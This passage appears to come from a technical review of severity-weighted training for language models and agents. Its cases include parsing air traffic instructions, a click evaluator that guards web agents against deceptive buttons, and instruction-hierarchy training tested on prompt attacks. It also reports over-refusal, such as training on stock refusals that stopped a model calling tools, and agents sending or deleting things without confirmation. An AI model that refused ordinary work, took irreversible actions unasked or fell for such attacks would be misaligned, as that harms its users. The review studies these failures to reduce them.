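Air traffic controllers give pilots short spoken instructions, such as telling them to climb to a given altitude after passing a given point. Chang and colleagues trained language models to turn transcripts of these instructions into structured records. Each record lists the actions in the instruction and labels each piece of information, or *slot*, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude or a condition on when to act.

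The team derived severity weights from a questionnaire answered by 40 air traffic controllers, 30 from China and five each from Singapore and India. The controllers rated from 0 to 10 how severe it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of slot. The team then divided each mean rating by the highest one and rounded the results to a few levels.

| Slot | Mean rating | Divided by the highest mean | Weight |
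|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

Rounding changed most weights only slightly but raised the weight for speed from 0.29 to 0.4. The team chose its own weights for slots that the questionnaire left out, such as 0.2 for the name of the control unit. The controllers largely agreed about callsigns (the standard deviation of their ratings was 1.1) but much less about conditions (2.5). They may have had different cases in mind, since a condition can be a caution about turbulence or the point after which a climb becomes legal.

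The study's main measure of success, AR-Geo, is a weighted geometric mean over the slots that belong to an action:

$$\text{AR-Geo} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here m_i is 1 if the model recovers slot i exactly and 0 if it does not, and ε = 0.00001 keeps the logarithm finite. An action that the model misses altogether scores zero. Since log(1 + ε) is practically zero, the correct slots add nothing to the upper sum, and the formula reduces to

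$$\text{AR-Geo} \approx 10^{-5f}$$

where f is the missed slots' share of the total weight. An ordinary weighted average would give 1 − f. In an example from the paper, a controller tells an aircraft to turn to a new heading and contact the tower. The weights are 1.0 for the callsign, 0.8 for the heading, 0.4 for the frequency and 0.2 for the name of the unit.

| Missed slot | Share of the weight | Weighted average | AR-Geo |
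|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Heading | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Under the weighted average, a model that misses the heading still scores two thirds for getting the callsign, frequency and unit right. Under AR-Geo it scores almost nothing, and recovering the minor slots can't make up for the missed heading. Longer instructions reduce the penalty slightly because more correct slots make f smaller. If the total weight were 4.0, a model with the same error would score 0.1.

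The exact scores also depend on ε. With ε = 0.001, the missed frequency would score 0.32 instead of 0.15. Chang and colleagues report that their published scores stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. A single AR-Geo value therefore means little, but one can still compare two models at the same ε.

The most important comparison here tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 instructions. "Strict recovery" is the share of instructions for which the model gets every action and slot right. F1 penalizes both missed and invented labels and counts all slots equally.

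| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-Geo | 0.109 | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Strict recovery | 0.080 | 0.396 | 0.584 |
| All actions correct | 0.432 | 0.464 | 0.638 |
| F1 | 0.308 | 0.700 | 0.772 |

The weighted model did better on every measure, but it also trained for longer. According to the paper's appendix, it made three passes over the 2,035 training examples in about 89 minutes, while the unweighted model made two in about 57. A model that is still learning how to fill in the records would probably improve on all four measures with a third pass. The paper takes the rise in F1 as a sign that the weights improved critical slots without sacrificing the rest, but extra training would have the same effect. Without a three-pass run of plain cross-entropy, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.171 gain in AR-Geo came from the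 weights.

Headings improved most, with the share recovered rising from 20.8% to 67.7%. Some of this gain may come from models learning to split phrases as the annotators did, which would not make the records safer. The annotators split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a value, and a model that puts the whole phrase into one label is counted as having missed the heading. On 93 test instructions with numerical headings, most of the models that had not been fine-tuned kept the number in about 90% of cases, even though their scores for headings were low.

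AR-Geo and the training weights are both based on the controllers' ratings, so the metric might favour the weighted model simply because the two match. This seems a smaller problem than the unequal training, because strict recovery and F1 do not use the weights and both rose. When the team gave all slots equal weight in AR-Geo, the scores of eight models without fine-tuning changed by at most 0.020. Most of the difference between AR-Geo and ordinary accuracy comes from the geometric mean rather than the particular weights.

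The team also checked the metric against human judgement. Controllers rated 200 model outputs for how well they preserved the meaning of the instruction, with five ratings planned for each. AR-Geo had a correlation of 0.68 with the average ratings, compared with 0.59 for the weighted average and 0.44 for F1. In a second test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs, one of which had the higher F1 but lost a critical item. AR-Geo agreed with their choice 76% of the time and F1 41%. The design put F1 at a disadvantage, since F1 always scored the output with the lost item higher. The 41% figure also implies that controllers preferred that output in about 41% of the pairs, so "critical" in the schema did not always match their judgement. Both tests assessed the metric, and controllers did not compare the outputs of the weighted and unweighted models in either.

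A better prompt can also produce large gains. With domain rules and worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B reached an AR-Geo of 0.489 without fine-tuning, close to the 0.515 from fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, reached 0.707 with the same kind of prompt, slightly above the Qwen model with severity-weighted training.

In a second task, the model reads a pilot's repetition of an instruction and judges whether it contains an error and, if so, how dangerous it is. Training gave examples with several critical errors a weight of 2.0 and correct repetitions a weight of 0.7, with further weights for the parts of the answer that state the risk. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the risk level rose from 38.2% to 90.6%. The results don't include a model trained on this task with plain cross-entropy, so they measure the benefit of fine-tuning as a whole.

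Weighted training did not reliably reduce the share of cases in which the model underestimated the danger. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 15.7% to 8.3%, but a detailed prompt alone had already brought it down to 8.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, training made the risk ratings far more accurate, but the share rose from 3.1% to 8.0%. Before training, this model got the risk level right only 24.4% of the time but seldom rated a danger too low, probably because it rated most things too high.

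### Approving a deceptive click

Web pages can contain fake download buttons, misleading advertisements and pop-ups that look like the next step of a task. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the evaluator, to protect software agents from these by checking each click before the agent makes it. The evaluator takes the screen, the task and the click's position as input and labels the click as useful, ineffective or deceptive, with a confidence γ between 0 and 1. The agent makes the click only if the label is "useful".

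The evaluator learns by reinforcement learning. A correct label earns a reward of γ, and a wrong one earns

$$-\alpha\,\omega\,\gamma$$

The severity weight ω is 10 when the evaluator approves a deceptive click and 1 when it blocks a useful one. For errors on ineffective clicks, ω is between 1 and 2, depending on an "attention scalar", which is the share of the screen taken up by the kind of region the evaluator wrongly named. The factor α adjusts the penalty according to the click's position and the true region's size, and is meant to be smaller in ambiguous cases.

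Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the reward one at a time. A "fatal error" is a deceptive click that the evaluator approves.

| Reward | Pass rate | Fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 55.9% | 9.75% |
| Without the attention scalar | 55.0% | 13.07% |
| Without α | 53.0% | 17.25% |
| Without the severity weight | 51.4% | 27.53% |
| Confidence only | 55.3% | 12.37% |

Removing the severity weight nearly tripled the fatal errors, and the paper calls the weight the most critical component. The last row makes that claim harder to accept. A reward based only on confidence presumably has no severity weight either, yet its fatal error rate was less than half that of the reward missing only the severity weight. Some other part of the full reward must therefore increase fatal errors when the severity weight is absent.

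The formula for α divides by the true region's share of the screen, so the loss penalizes errors on small regions more heavily. In the benchmark, deceptive elements cover 2.1% of the image on average and correct ones 0.8%. Other things being equal, the penalty for blocking a useful click is then about 2.6 times the penalty for approving a deceptive one, which would teach the evaluator to approve too readily. A severity weight of 10 more than reverses this imbalance. The researchers also limited α to a fixed range, and the imbalance would disappear if most values reached the upper limit. If α did bias the evaluator this way, much of the severity weight's effect was to correct that bias.

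The table also shows that the reward with a severity weight but no α had a higher fatal error rate than the confidence-only reward, 17.25% against 12.37%. To isolate the severity weight's effect, the team would have had to add it to the confidence-only reward and change nothing else. In the fairest comparison in the table, the full reward's fatal error rate was 2.6 percentage points lower than the confidence-only reward's, with no loss in the pass rate. But with one figure per reward, it isn't clear whether a second training run would show the same difference.

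The complete system, DUDE, adds a second stage in which another model writes short notes about the evaluator's past mistakes and puts them in the evaluator's prompt. On 200 test tasks, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell for a deception 23.5% of the time when it worked alone and 1.5% of the time with an evaluator built on the same model. Its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller evaluator, the agent fell for no deceptions, but its success rate dropped to 35.5% because the evaluator was too cautious. These figures compare an agent with an evaluator to an agent without one, so they don't isolate the effect of the severity weight.

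In a test of the two stages, severity-weighted training alone raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-4B from 6.5% to 28.0%, but it also raised deceptions from 2.0% to 5.5% (from 4 tasks to 11). Zhang and colleagues attribute the added deceptions to overconfidence near the edges of regions. Deceptions fell to zero only when the evaluator also had the written notes.

### Token rewards in machine translation

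Machine translation researchers had tried severity-based rewards some years earlier. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) observed in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* that a single score for a sentence doesn't show what went wrong. In their example, one translation with several minor errors and another with major errors both score 70.

The method uses xCOMET, an automatic evaluation model that marks the errors in a translation and rates each as minor, major or critical. Each token in a marked passage receives a reward based on that rating. The translation model generates a whole sentence, and reinforcement learning then updates each token according to its own reward. Translation suits this approach because sampled sentences often contain errors, whereas destructive commands rarely appear in samples.

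The researchers trained a dedicated translation model, NLLB, on English–French and English–German data, and two larger language models on English–German data alone. They compared rewards for whole sentences with rewards for single tokens. Token rewards produced better translations by both automatic measures and human evaluation, and the mean reward rose more steadily during training. But the two methods differ in how often they give feedback as well as in severity, since token rewards give feedback at every word and sentence rewards give one number for the whole output. Testing token rewards that counted every error equally would have separated the benefit of frequent feedback from the benefit of severity ratings.

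xCOMET also served as one of the evaluation measures, which gives an advantage to any model trained on its judgements. The researchers used several other automatic measures alongside it to reduce this bias.

Translation already had a standard scale for counting minor, major and critical errors, but Ramos and colleagues found that it did not work well as a reward without changes. They write that the weights need further adjustment for each task, and they propose a new mapping from severity to reward. A scale that human evaluators use to compare finished translations may therefore be a poor training signal. Adjusting the weights also makes them harder to interpret, because a weight tuned for training performance no longer measures how bad an error is.

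### Preference training with and without severity

In one of the cleanest comparisons, Alqahtani and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 8,386 preference pairs in which the rejected answer contains invented details. They trained one version with standard DPO and another with HSA-DPO, which puts a severity weight on the rejected answer. Both versions used the same pairs, starting model and training settings.

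The team also trained two models with a severity margin, but on altered data. Two AI judges checked each pair, and the team kept it if either judge approved. LLaVA then rewrote the preferred answer in many of the remaining pairs, and a third judge decided which rewrites to keep. For the second margin model, the judges also saw two worked examples. They accepted fewer pairs at first, and the final set contained 746 repaired pairs, compared with 244 for the first model.

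The first two measures in the table come from Object HalBench, which tests for invented objects. The last two come from AMBER, which also measures how much of the image a description covers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.00 | 15.72 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
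| Standard DPO | 37.67 | 11.98 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| HSA-DPO, same pairs | 38.00 | 11.74 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Severity margin, first set of pairs | 36.00 | 10.41 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
| Severity margin, second set of pairs | 40.33 | 12.81 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

Preference training clearly helped, but weighting it by severity added almost nothing. Standard DPO and HSA-DPO are nearly tied on every measure. The first margin model has the best scores on Object HalBench, where lower is better, and is 1.67 points below standard DPO on the first measure. The second margin model used the same loss and margin formula but scored 4.33 points worse than the first, so changes in the data alone can outweigh the apparent benefit of the margin. A small effect is unsurprising because the largest margin in these runs was only 0.05.

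Every trained model described slightly less of the image than the original model did. On a separate test with yes-or-no questions about objects, the share of present objects that the model recognised fell from 79.1% to about 78%. Standard DPO led to the same declines, so they seem to come from preference training in general. The study doesn't report over-refusal.

None of these benchmarks weights errors by severity. A model that stopped hallucinating people but still hallucinated cushions could score the same as one that did the reverse. HSA-DPO may therefore have prevented more of the serious errors, but the published scores would not show it.

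In their work on conflicting instructions, Bolliger and Jäger also kept the starting model, preference data, curriculum and other settings constant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with standard DPO and with two kinds of margin. The bilateral margin, already described, ranges from 0.3 to 4.8. The linear margin depends only on the distance between the two levels of trust and ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. The team chose the shared settings in a search with the margins switched on, which may have put standard DPO at a slight disadvantage.

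The first results column in the table gives the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the more trusted instruction, averaged over the ten pairs of levels. The refusal rate is for matching prompts without a conflict. The last column gives results for the same conflicts written as plain text, without the markers that identify each level. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless prompts refused | Plain-text conflicts resolved correctly |
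|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.2% | 9.2% | 49.3% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% | 79.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 5.7% | 79.3% |

The model trained with the bilateral margin resolved 2.4 percentage points more conflicts than the one trained with standard DPO and refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Both margins reduced excessive refusals, even though they penalise serious violations more heavily. The paper compares the linear margin to a regulariser, a constraint that sacrifices some performance on the training task to improve behaviour elsewhere.

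The gain in conflict resolution is less certain than the drop in refusals. A moderate margin lowered the score by 9.5 points and a larger one raised it by 2.4, which is odd if margins help in proportion to their size. The same pattern appears in the most severe conflict, in which a tool's output contradicts the platform's own rules. The model got 90.0% of these cases right with no margin, 75.0% with a margin of 1.2 and 97.5% with a margin of 4.8. All the scores for this conflict are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the bilateral margin beat standard DPO by perhaps three answers. Bolliger and Jäger trained each version only once, and if a small change in the loss can move the average by 9.5 points, a difference of 2.4 could easily be chance.

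Other parts of the system had much larger effects on refusal. Each token carries an added signal of its trust level. When the researchers removed this signal from the linear version, the model refused 57.6% of the harmless prompts instead of 2.4%. The bilateral version was also slightly less robust on TensorTrust, a collection of prompt attacks written by the public. The design excludes agents that take actions, so the results don't cover tool calls.

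### Calls that must not be produced

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, come closest to addressing the problem of the deleted database. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which an agent can search a calendar, send emails or delete events. Each tool has a label for its effect on the world. A *read* changes nothing, a *write* makes a change that someone can correct later, and a *destructive* call can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

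These labels let a program check an agent's record without human judges. A record is safe if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent did not repeat any action that would take effect again, and it read the current data before changing it. On the main test set, the original Qwen3-4B model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times.

Training on correct examples produced most of the improvement. Qwen3-4B's task completion rate rose from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in the training data, from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of tasks and irrelevant tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training.

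The researchers then tested whether examples of bad calls could improve the model further. Each bad example follows the same conversation as a good one up to the mistake, and training lowers the probability of only the mistaken call. In principle, this can single out a deletion, which plain cross-entropy cannot do. They compared three objectives. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of the unwanted tokens. Negative preference optimisation does the same but uses a reference model to keep the effect from growing too strong. DPO contrasts the bad call with the good one. A control model continued ordinary training on good examples alone, and all four models started from the same fine-tuned model.

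None of the three objectives beat the control on any held-out test. A ceiling on the scores can't explain this result, because the completion rates were only 81% and 83%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the learning comes from positive examples. Three mistakes in scaling the losses had made an earlier round of their experiments fail without any visible error, and this comparison uses the corrected losses.

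This is evidence against the hope that a model will become safe if training penalises dangerous calls heavily enough. It does not directly test severity weights, because it compares types of objective rather than the weight on each mistake, and the 19 classes of bad examples include redundant look-ups as well as violations of the safety rules. The bad calls also came from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs might work better, because it penalises the mistakes the model currently makes.

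Safe habits transferred only partly to new tools. The trained models tended to tie the habit of asking for confirmation to particular tool names, and they lost much of it in the online shop. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A model that learns from a severity weight to be careful with one deletion command may therefore be no more careful with a different one.

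Training for caution can also badly damage a model's tool use. Public tool-use datasets contain many stock refusals, and including them in training lowered accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an independent benchmark, from 88.0% to 31.4%. The model had learned not to call tools at all, although its EffectWorld scores were still excellent. Removing the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%.

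### What the comparisons held constant

| Comparison | Differences other than the severity term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: weighted or plain cross-entropy | Three training passes instead of two | AR-Geo 0.686 against 0.515 |
| Zhang and colleagues: reward with or without the severity weight | None reported, but α may favour approval when the weight is absent | Fatal errors 9.75% against 27.53% |
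| Ramos and colleagues: token or sentence rewards | Feedback on every token instead of once per sentence | Better translations with token rewards |
| Alqahtani and colleagues: HSA-DPO or standard DPO | None reported | Descriptions with invented objects 38.00% against 37.67% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues: severity margin or standard DPO | Filtered and repaired training pairs | 36.00% and 40.33% against 37.67% |
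| Bolliger and Jäger: bilateral margin or standard DPO | None reported | Conflicts resolved 83.8% against 81.4%, refusals 5.7% against 12.0% |
| Kovalenko and Redchych: penalties on bad calls or good examples only | The penalties apply to many kinds of mistake, not only severe ones | No gain on held-out tests |

The two best-controlled comparisons test a severity-based DPO loss against standard DPO on identical data, and both show small effects on accuracy. Where effects look large, either something else also changed or the ablation result has another plausible explanation. Severity weights can probably help when the rest of the training is sound, but none of these studies has measured by how much.

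The severity weights also covered a narrow range. The slot weights in air traffic control differ by a factor of five at most, and the penalty for approving a deceptive click is ten times that for blocking a useful one. A lost production database could easily be a thousand times as bad as a wrong answer in a chat, and these experiments give little idea of whether training would remain stable with weights that far apart. They also used counts of wrong slots, bad clicks, invented objects and disobeyed instructions, sometimes weighted, as a substitute for measuring harm.

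None of these experiments compares a severity-weighted objective with DRO on the same task. The argument that robust training neglects low-loss harm therefore rests on calculations of the weights and on the theorems of Hu and colleagues, not on a direct test in these studies. A team could run such a test on the air traffic data by training the same model with plain cross-entropy, with CVaR over the highest token losses, with slot weights, and with CVaR over the weighted losses. Each version would need the same number of passes and several random seeds, and the team would compare how often each model gets an altitude, a runway or a callsign wrong.

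## When a severity weight has little effect on the trained model

A severity weight can be accurate and still barely change the trained model. If a neural network can fit all its training data and trains for long enough, it tends towards the same decisions whatever the severity weights are. In reinforcement learning, a weight on a harmful output has no direct effect until the model produces that output during training.

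### Networks that fit all their data

When a small model can learn only one of two rules, weights on the training examples can change which one it learns. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly can learn both. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) tested how weights affect networks of this kind. An importance weight multiplies the loss on an example, usually to correct for a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. A severity weight multiplies the loss in the same way.

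The researchers trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. They varied the ratio between the weights on the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and tracked the share of test images it labelled as dogs.

Early in training, the weights had a large effect on the share of dogs, but the effect faded, and by the end there was no clear relationship between the two. The networks also made much the same decisions on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label is a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some random variation.

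Byrd and Lipton saw the same effect with text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the models with more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. After a normal run, the weights would still have been affecting the model's decisions.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weight's effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still showed some effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation, and they could not explain exactly why.

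When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the cats or dogs, the network labelled more images as the other class, and giving more weight to the remaining examples of the reduced class did not correct this. Discarding safe commands and giving more weight to destructive ones are not interchangeable for a network that fits all its data, although Elkan treats them as if they were.

### Why the effect fades

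In a choice between two answers, the margin m is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is close to exp(−m) when the margin is large. A weight w then has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 1,000 therefore has the same effect as a margin difference of only 6.9. Once a network classifies every example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the network's scores. As the margins grow, the fixed difference of 6.9 becomes smaller relative to them and has less effect.

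Suppose a classifier has to recognise destructive commands from a single feature x. The training data contain one destructive command at x = 0 and one safe command at x = 1. The classifier's score is a(x − b), and it labels a command as safe if x is above the boundary b. If the destructive example has a weight of 1,000, the loss is approximately

$$1{,}000\,e^{-ab} + e^{-a(1-b)}$$

For a given a, this is lowest at b = 0.5 + ln(1,000)/(2a). Without the weight, the best boundary is always 0.5.

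| Scale of the scores, a | Boundary with a weight of 1,000 | Label for a new destructive command at x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.845 | Destructive |
| 20 | 0.673 | Destructive |
| 100 | 0.535 | Safe |
| 1,000 | 0.503 | Safe |

Both training examples have the correct label in every row, so the training error gives no warning of the change.

A shift of 6.9 makes the wrong output about 1,000 times less likely. But at a = 100, the probability of an error on either training example is already below 10⁻²⁰, so reducing it further has no practical benefit. On the new command at 0.6, the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability above 99%.

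*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent on a loss with an exponential tail approaches the maximum-margin solution for any positive weights within fixed limits. That solution keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights don't change this solution. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't move it any closer to the boundary.

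The weights do affect how quickly training approaches the maximum-margin solution. Xu and colleagues' bound on the distance from that solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to a million. A developer who stops training early may keep much of the weights' effect as a result.

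When no boundary separates the training data, the weights help determine the final solution, however long training lasts. Noisy labels alone may not make the data inseparable. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the cats and dogs the wrong label, the true classes overlapped, but the network could still fit every training example, and the weights again had little effect.

Robust objectives have the same weakness because they also work by reweighting examples. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which DRO with cross-entropy needed regularisation before its weights had the intended effect.

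### Ways to restore the effect

Early stopping and L2 regularisation both keep the scores from growing too far. In the example above, a penalty that held a at 20 would keep the boundary at 0.673. But the strength of the penalty would determine how much a severity of 1,000 counts. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of severity shouldn't be set through regularisation, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty's strength.

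Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They blame its exponential tail and replace it with one that falls more slowly. In their main experiments, the loss is 1/m once the margin exceeds 1. Scaling all the margins up by ten then divides every term in the loss by ten, so the weights keep their relative influence. In the example, the best boundary with a weight of 1,000 is

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{1{,}000}}{1 + \sqrt{1{,}000}} = 0.97$$

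at any scale large enough for both margins to exceed 1.

They tested the loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data, and on a small sample of CelebA's photographs of faces. They trained every network until it fitted all the training examples. With the same kind of weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy on both datasets, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Early stopping improved test accuracy with both losses, and the new loss was then clearly ahead only on the cats and dogs.

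The weights that work best with this loss are harder to interpret. In the theoretical analysis, correcting for a class that is 10 times rarer takes a weight of about 1,000. In the experiments, raising the ordinary weights to the power of 1.5 or 2, the largest powers that kept training stable, also improved the results. A developer would probably have to tune a severity weight in the same way, as with the severity-based rewards in machine translation.

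Class-specific margins are another possible remedy, but their effect depends on whether they add to the score or multiply it. An added margin c turns exp(−m) into exp(−(m − c)), which is the same as applying a weight of exp(c). Wang and colleagues therefore expect added margins to fail without regularisation or early stopping. In the tail of the loss, even the largest severity margin used in DPO, 4.8, is equivalent to a weight of about 122. Dividing m by a constant k for the severe class does have a lasting effect. As the scores grow, the best boundary in the example approaches k/(1 + k), or 0.75 for k = 3, instead of 0.5.

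The multiplier is difficult to choose. On the unbalanced cats-and-dogs dataset, a loss that combines both kinds of correction reached 58.6% accuracy with its inventors' published settings. A wider search of settings raised accuracy by 10%. The loss then scored 2% higher than the heavier-tailed loss, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty.

A cheaper option is to retrain only the last layer of the network on new examples. This layer has few parameters compared with the whole network, so it often cannot fit all the examples, and weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight on the rarer of two classes that makes the error rates equal:

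$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

Here π is the rare class's share of the data, and δ is the number of input features to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. The first term is the usual correction for class sizes, which gives a weight of 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. With one feature for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the weight that makes the two error rates equal is 7, and at δ = 0.39 it is 121. When δ exceeds 0.4, no weight can make them equal.

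The formula assumes a squared loss and data in two bell-shaped clusters, but it was useful on real photographs. The researchers counted only the features that carried most of the variation in the data, three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. With only 20 retraining examples from CelebA, the formula's weight gave a much lower error on the worse class than the usual correction did, but the results varied a good deal between runs. The formula is meant to equalize error rates, whereas a severity weight should give a lower error rate on the class whose errors do more damage.

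### Does this apply to language models?

The fading effect may be less of a problem for large language models. Developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, which is closer to the early phase of training, when severity weights matter. A text can also continue in many acceptable ways, so the loss stays well above zero. The air traffic model that seemed to benefit from severity weights was trained for only three passes through its data.

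Fine-tuning carries more risk because the datasets are small and developers often train on them repeatedly. Tool calls are also much more predictable than prose, so a model may fit its commands almost perfectly while still learning to write good explanations. In example D, where the safe command has a probability of 0.95, the margin is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, which is well below 6.9, so a weight of 1,000 still has a strong effect. At a probability of 0.999999, the margin is 13.8 and even the weighted gradient is only 0.001.

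The model in the BERT experiment chose between two labels and did not generate text, so the experiment does not settle whether a severity weight affects models that do. A developer could test this by training the same model with several different weights and measuring, after each pass through the training data, how often it makes the severe error on new prompts.

### Harmful outputs that never appear

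The other obstacle is rarity, since a penalty in a reward acts directly only on outputs that the model samples. If a model produces a destructive command once in 100,000 answers, the chance that 10,000 samples contain at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} = 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the program would need about 300,000 samples.

The problem also gets worse as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that as a model gets better at avoiding bad outputs, it samples fewer of them and so receives fewer direct corrections. The probability of a bad output can still fall indirectly, as good outputs become more probable or as the model learns from similar mistakes. But they note that even a failure rate of one in a million is a serious risk over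 billions of queries.

### Noise from large weights

When the destructive command does appear, a large weight makes the update erratic. Suppose the command's severity is 1,000, so that the expected harm is 0.01 units per answer. In about nine out of ten batches of 10,000 samples, the command never appears and the estimated harm is zero. A batch with one command gives an estimate of 0.1, ten times the true value. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.032. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over the same batch has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Multiplying the severity by ten would multiply the noise in the harm estimate by ten without making the command appear more often.

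Large weights cause a similar problem in training on fixed examples. If the gradients are about equally variable, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples. For a batch of 1,000 examples in which one has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, this comes to about 4. The program processes 1,000 examples but gets an update about as reliable as one from four. Limiting the size of each update would make training steadier, but it would also cancel much of the weight.

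Sampling the destructive command more often reduces the noise as well as the rarity. Suppose a second model produced the command in half of its outputs. The program could correct for the higher frequency by multiplying each command's severity by 0.00001/0.5, the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Each command would then contribute 0.02 units, and the average would still be 0.01. With only 100 samples, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.001, about 30 times lower than with 10,000 ordinary samples.

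### Learning to sample bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues train such a second model in a method called RePULSe. The second model, or sampler, learns to imitate a distribution that favours outputs with low rewards:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

The first factor is the main model's probability of the output, so the sampler concentrates on mistakes the main model might make. The second factor grows as the reward falls. If the destructive command has a reward of 0 and everything else has a reward of 1, then β = 10 raises the command's probability from 0.00001 to 0.18. Eight samples would then include the command at least once about 80% of the time.

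At each step, the main model receives an ordinary reinforcement-learning update on its own outputs, plus an update that lowers the log-probability of the sampler's bad outputs. Lowering the log-probability matters for rare outputs. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, which Kovalenko and Redchych tried on bad tool calls, scales its correction by p/(1 − p), so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets almost none. The sampler keeps training alongside the main model because the main model's likely mistakes change as it learns.

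In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. An output was bad if it contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Two standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE, quickly lowered this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower final value, with almost the same average reward.

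Two larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to draw out harmful answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

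Besides PPO and REINFORCE, the team tested two baselines that help explain the result. One was REINFORCE with an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls, which resembles a large severity weight on outputs the model happens to sample. The other used the same extra update as RePULSe but drew its samples from the main model. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, so the team gave the baselines twice as many updates.

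On both models, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average return (reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model) and the rate of bad outputs. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rarest. RePULSe's gain over the baseline with the exponential penalty supports the argument about rarity, because finding more bad outputs was more effective than penalizing sampled outputs more heavily.

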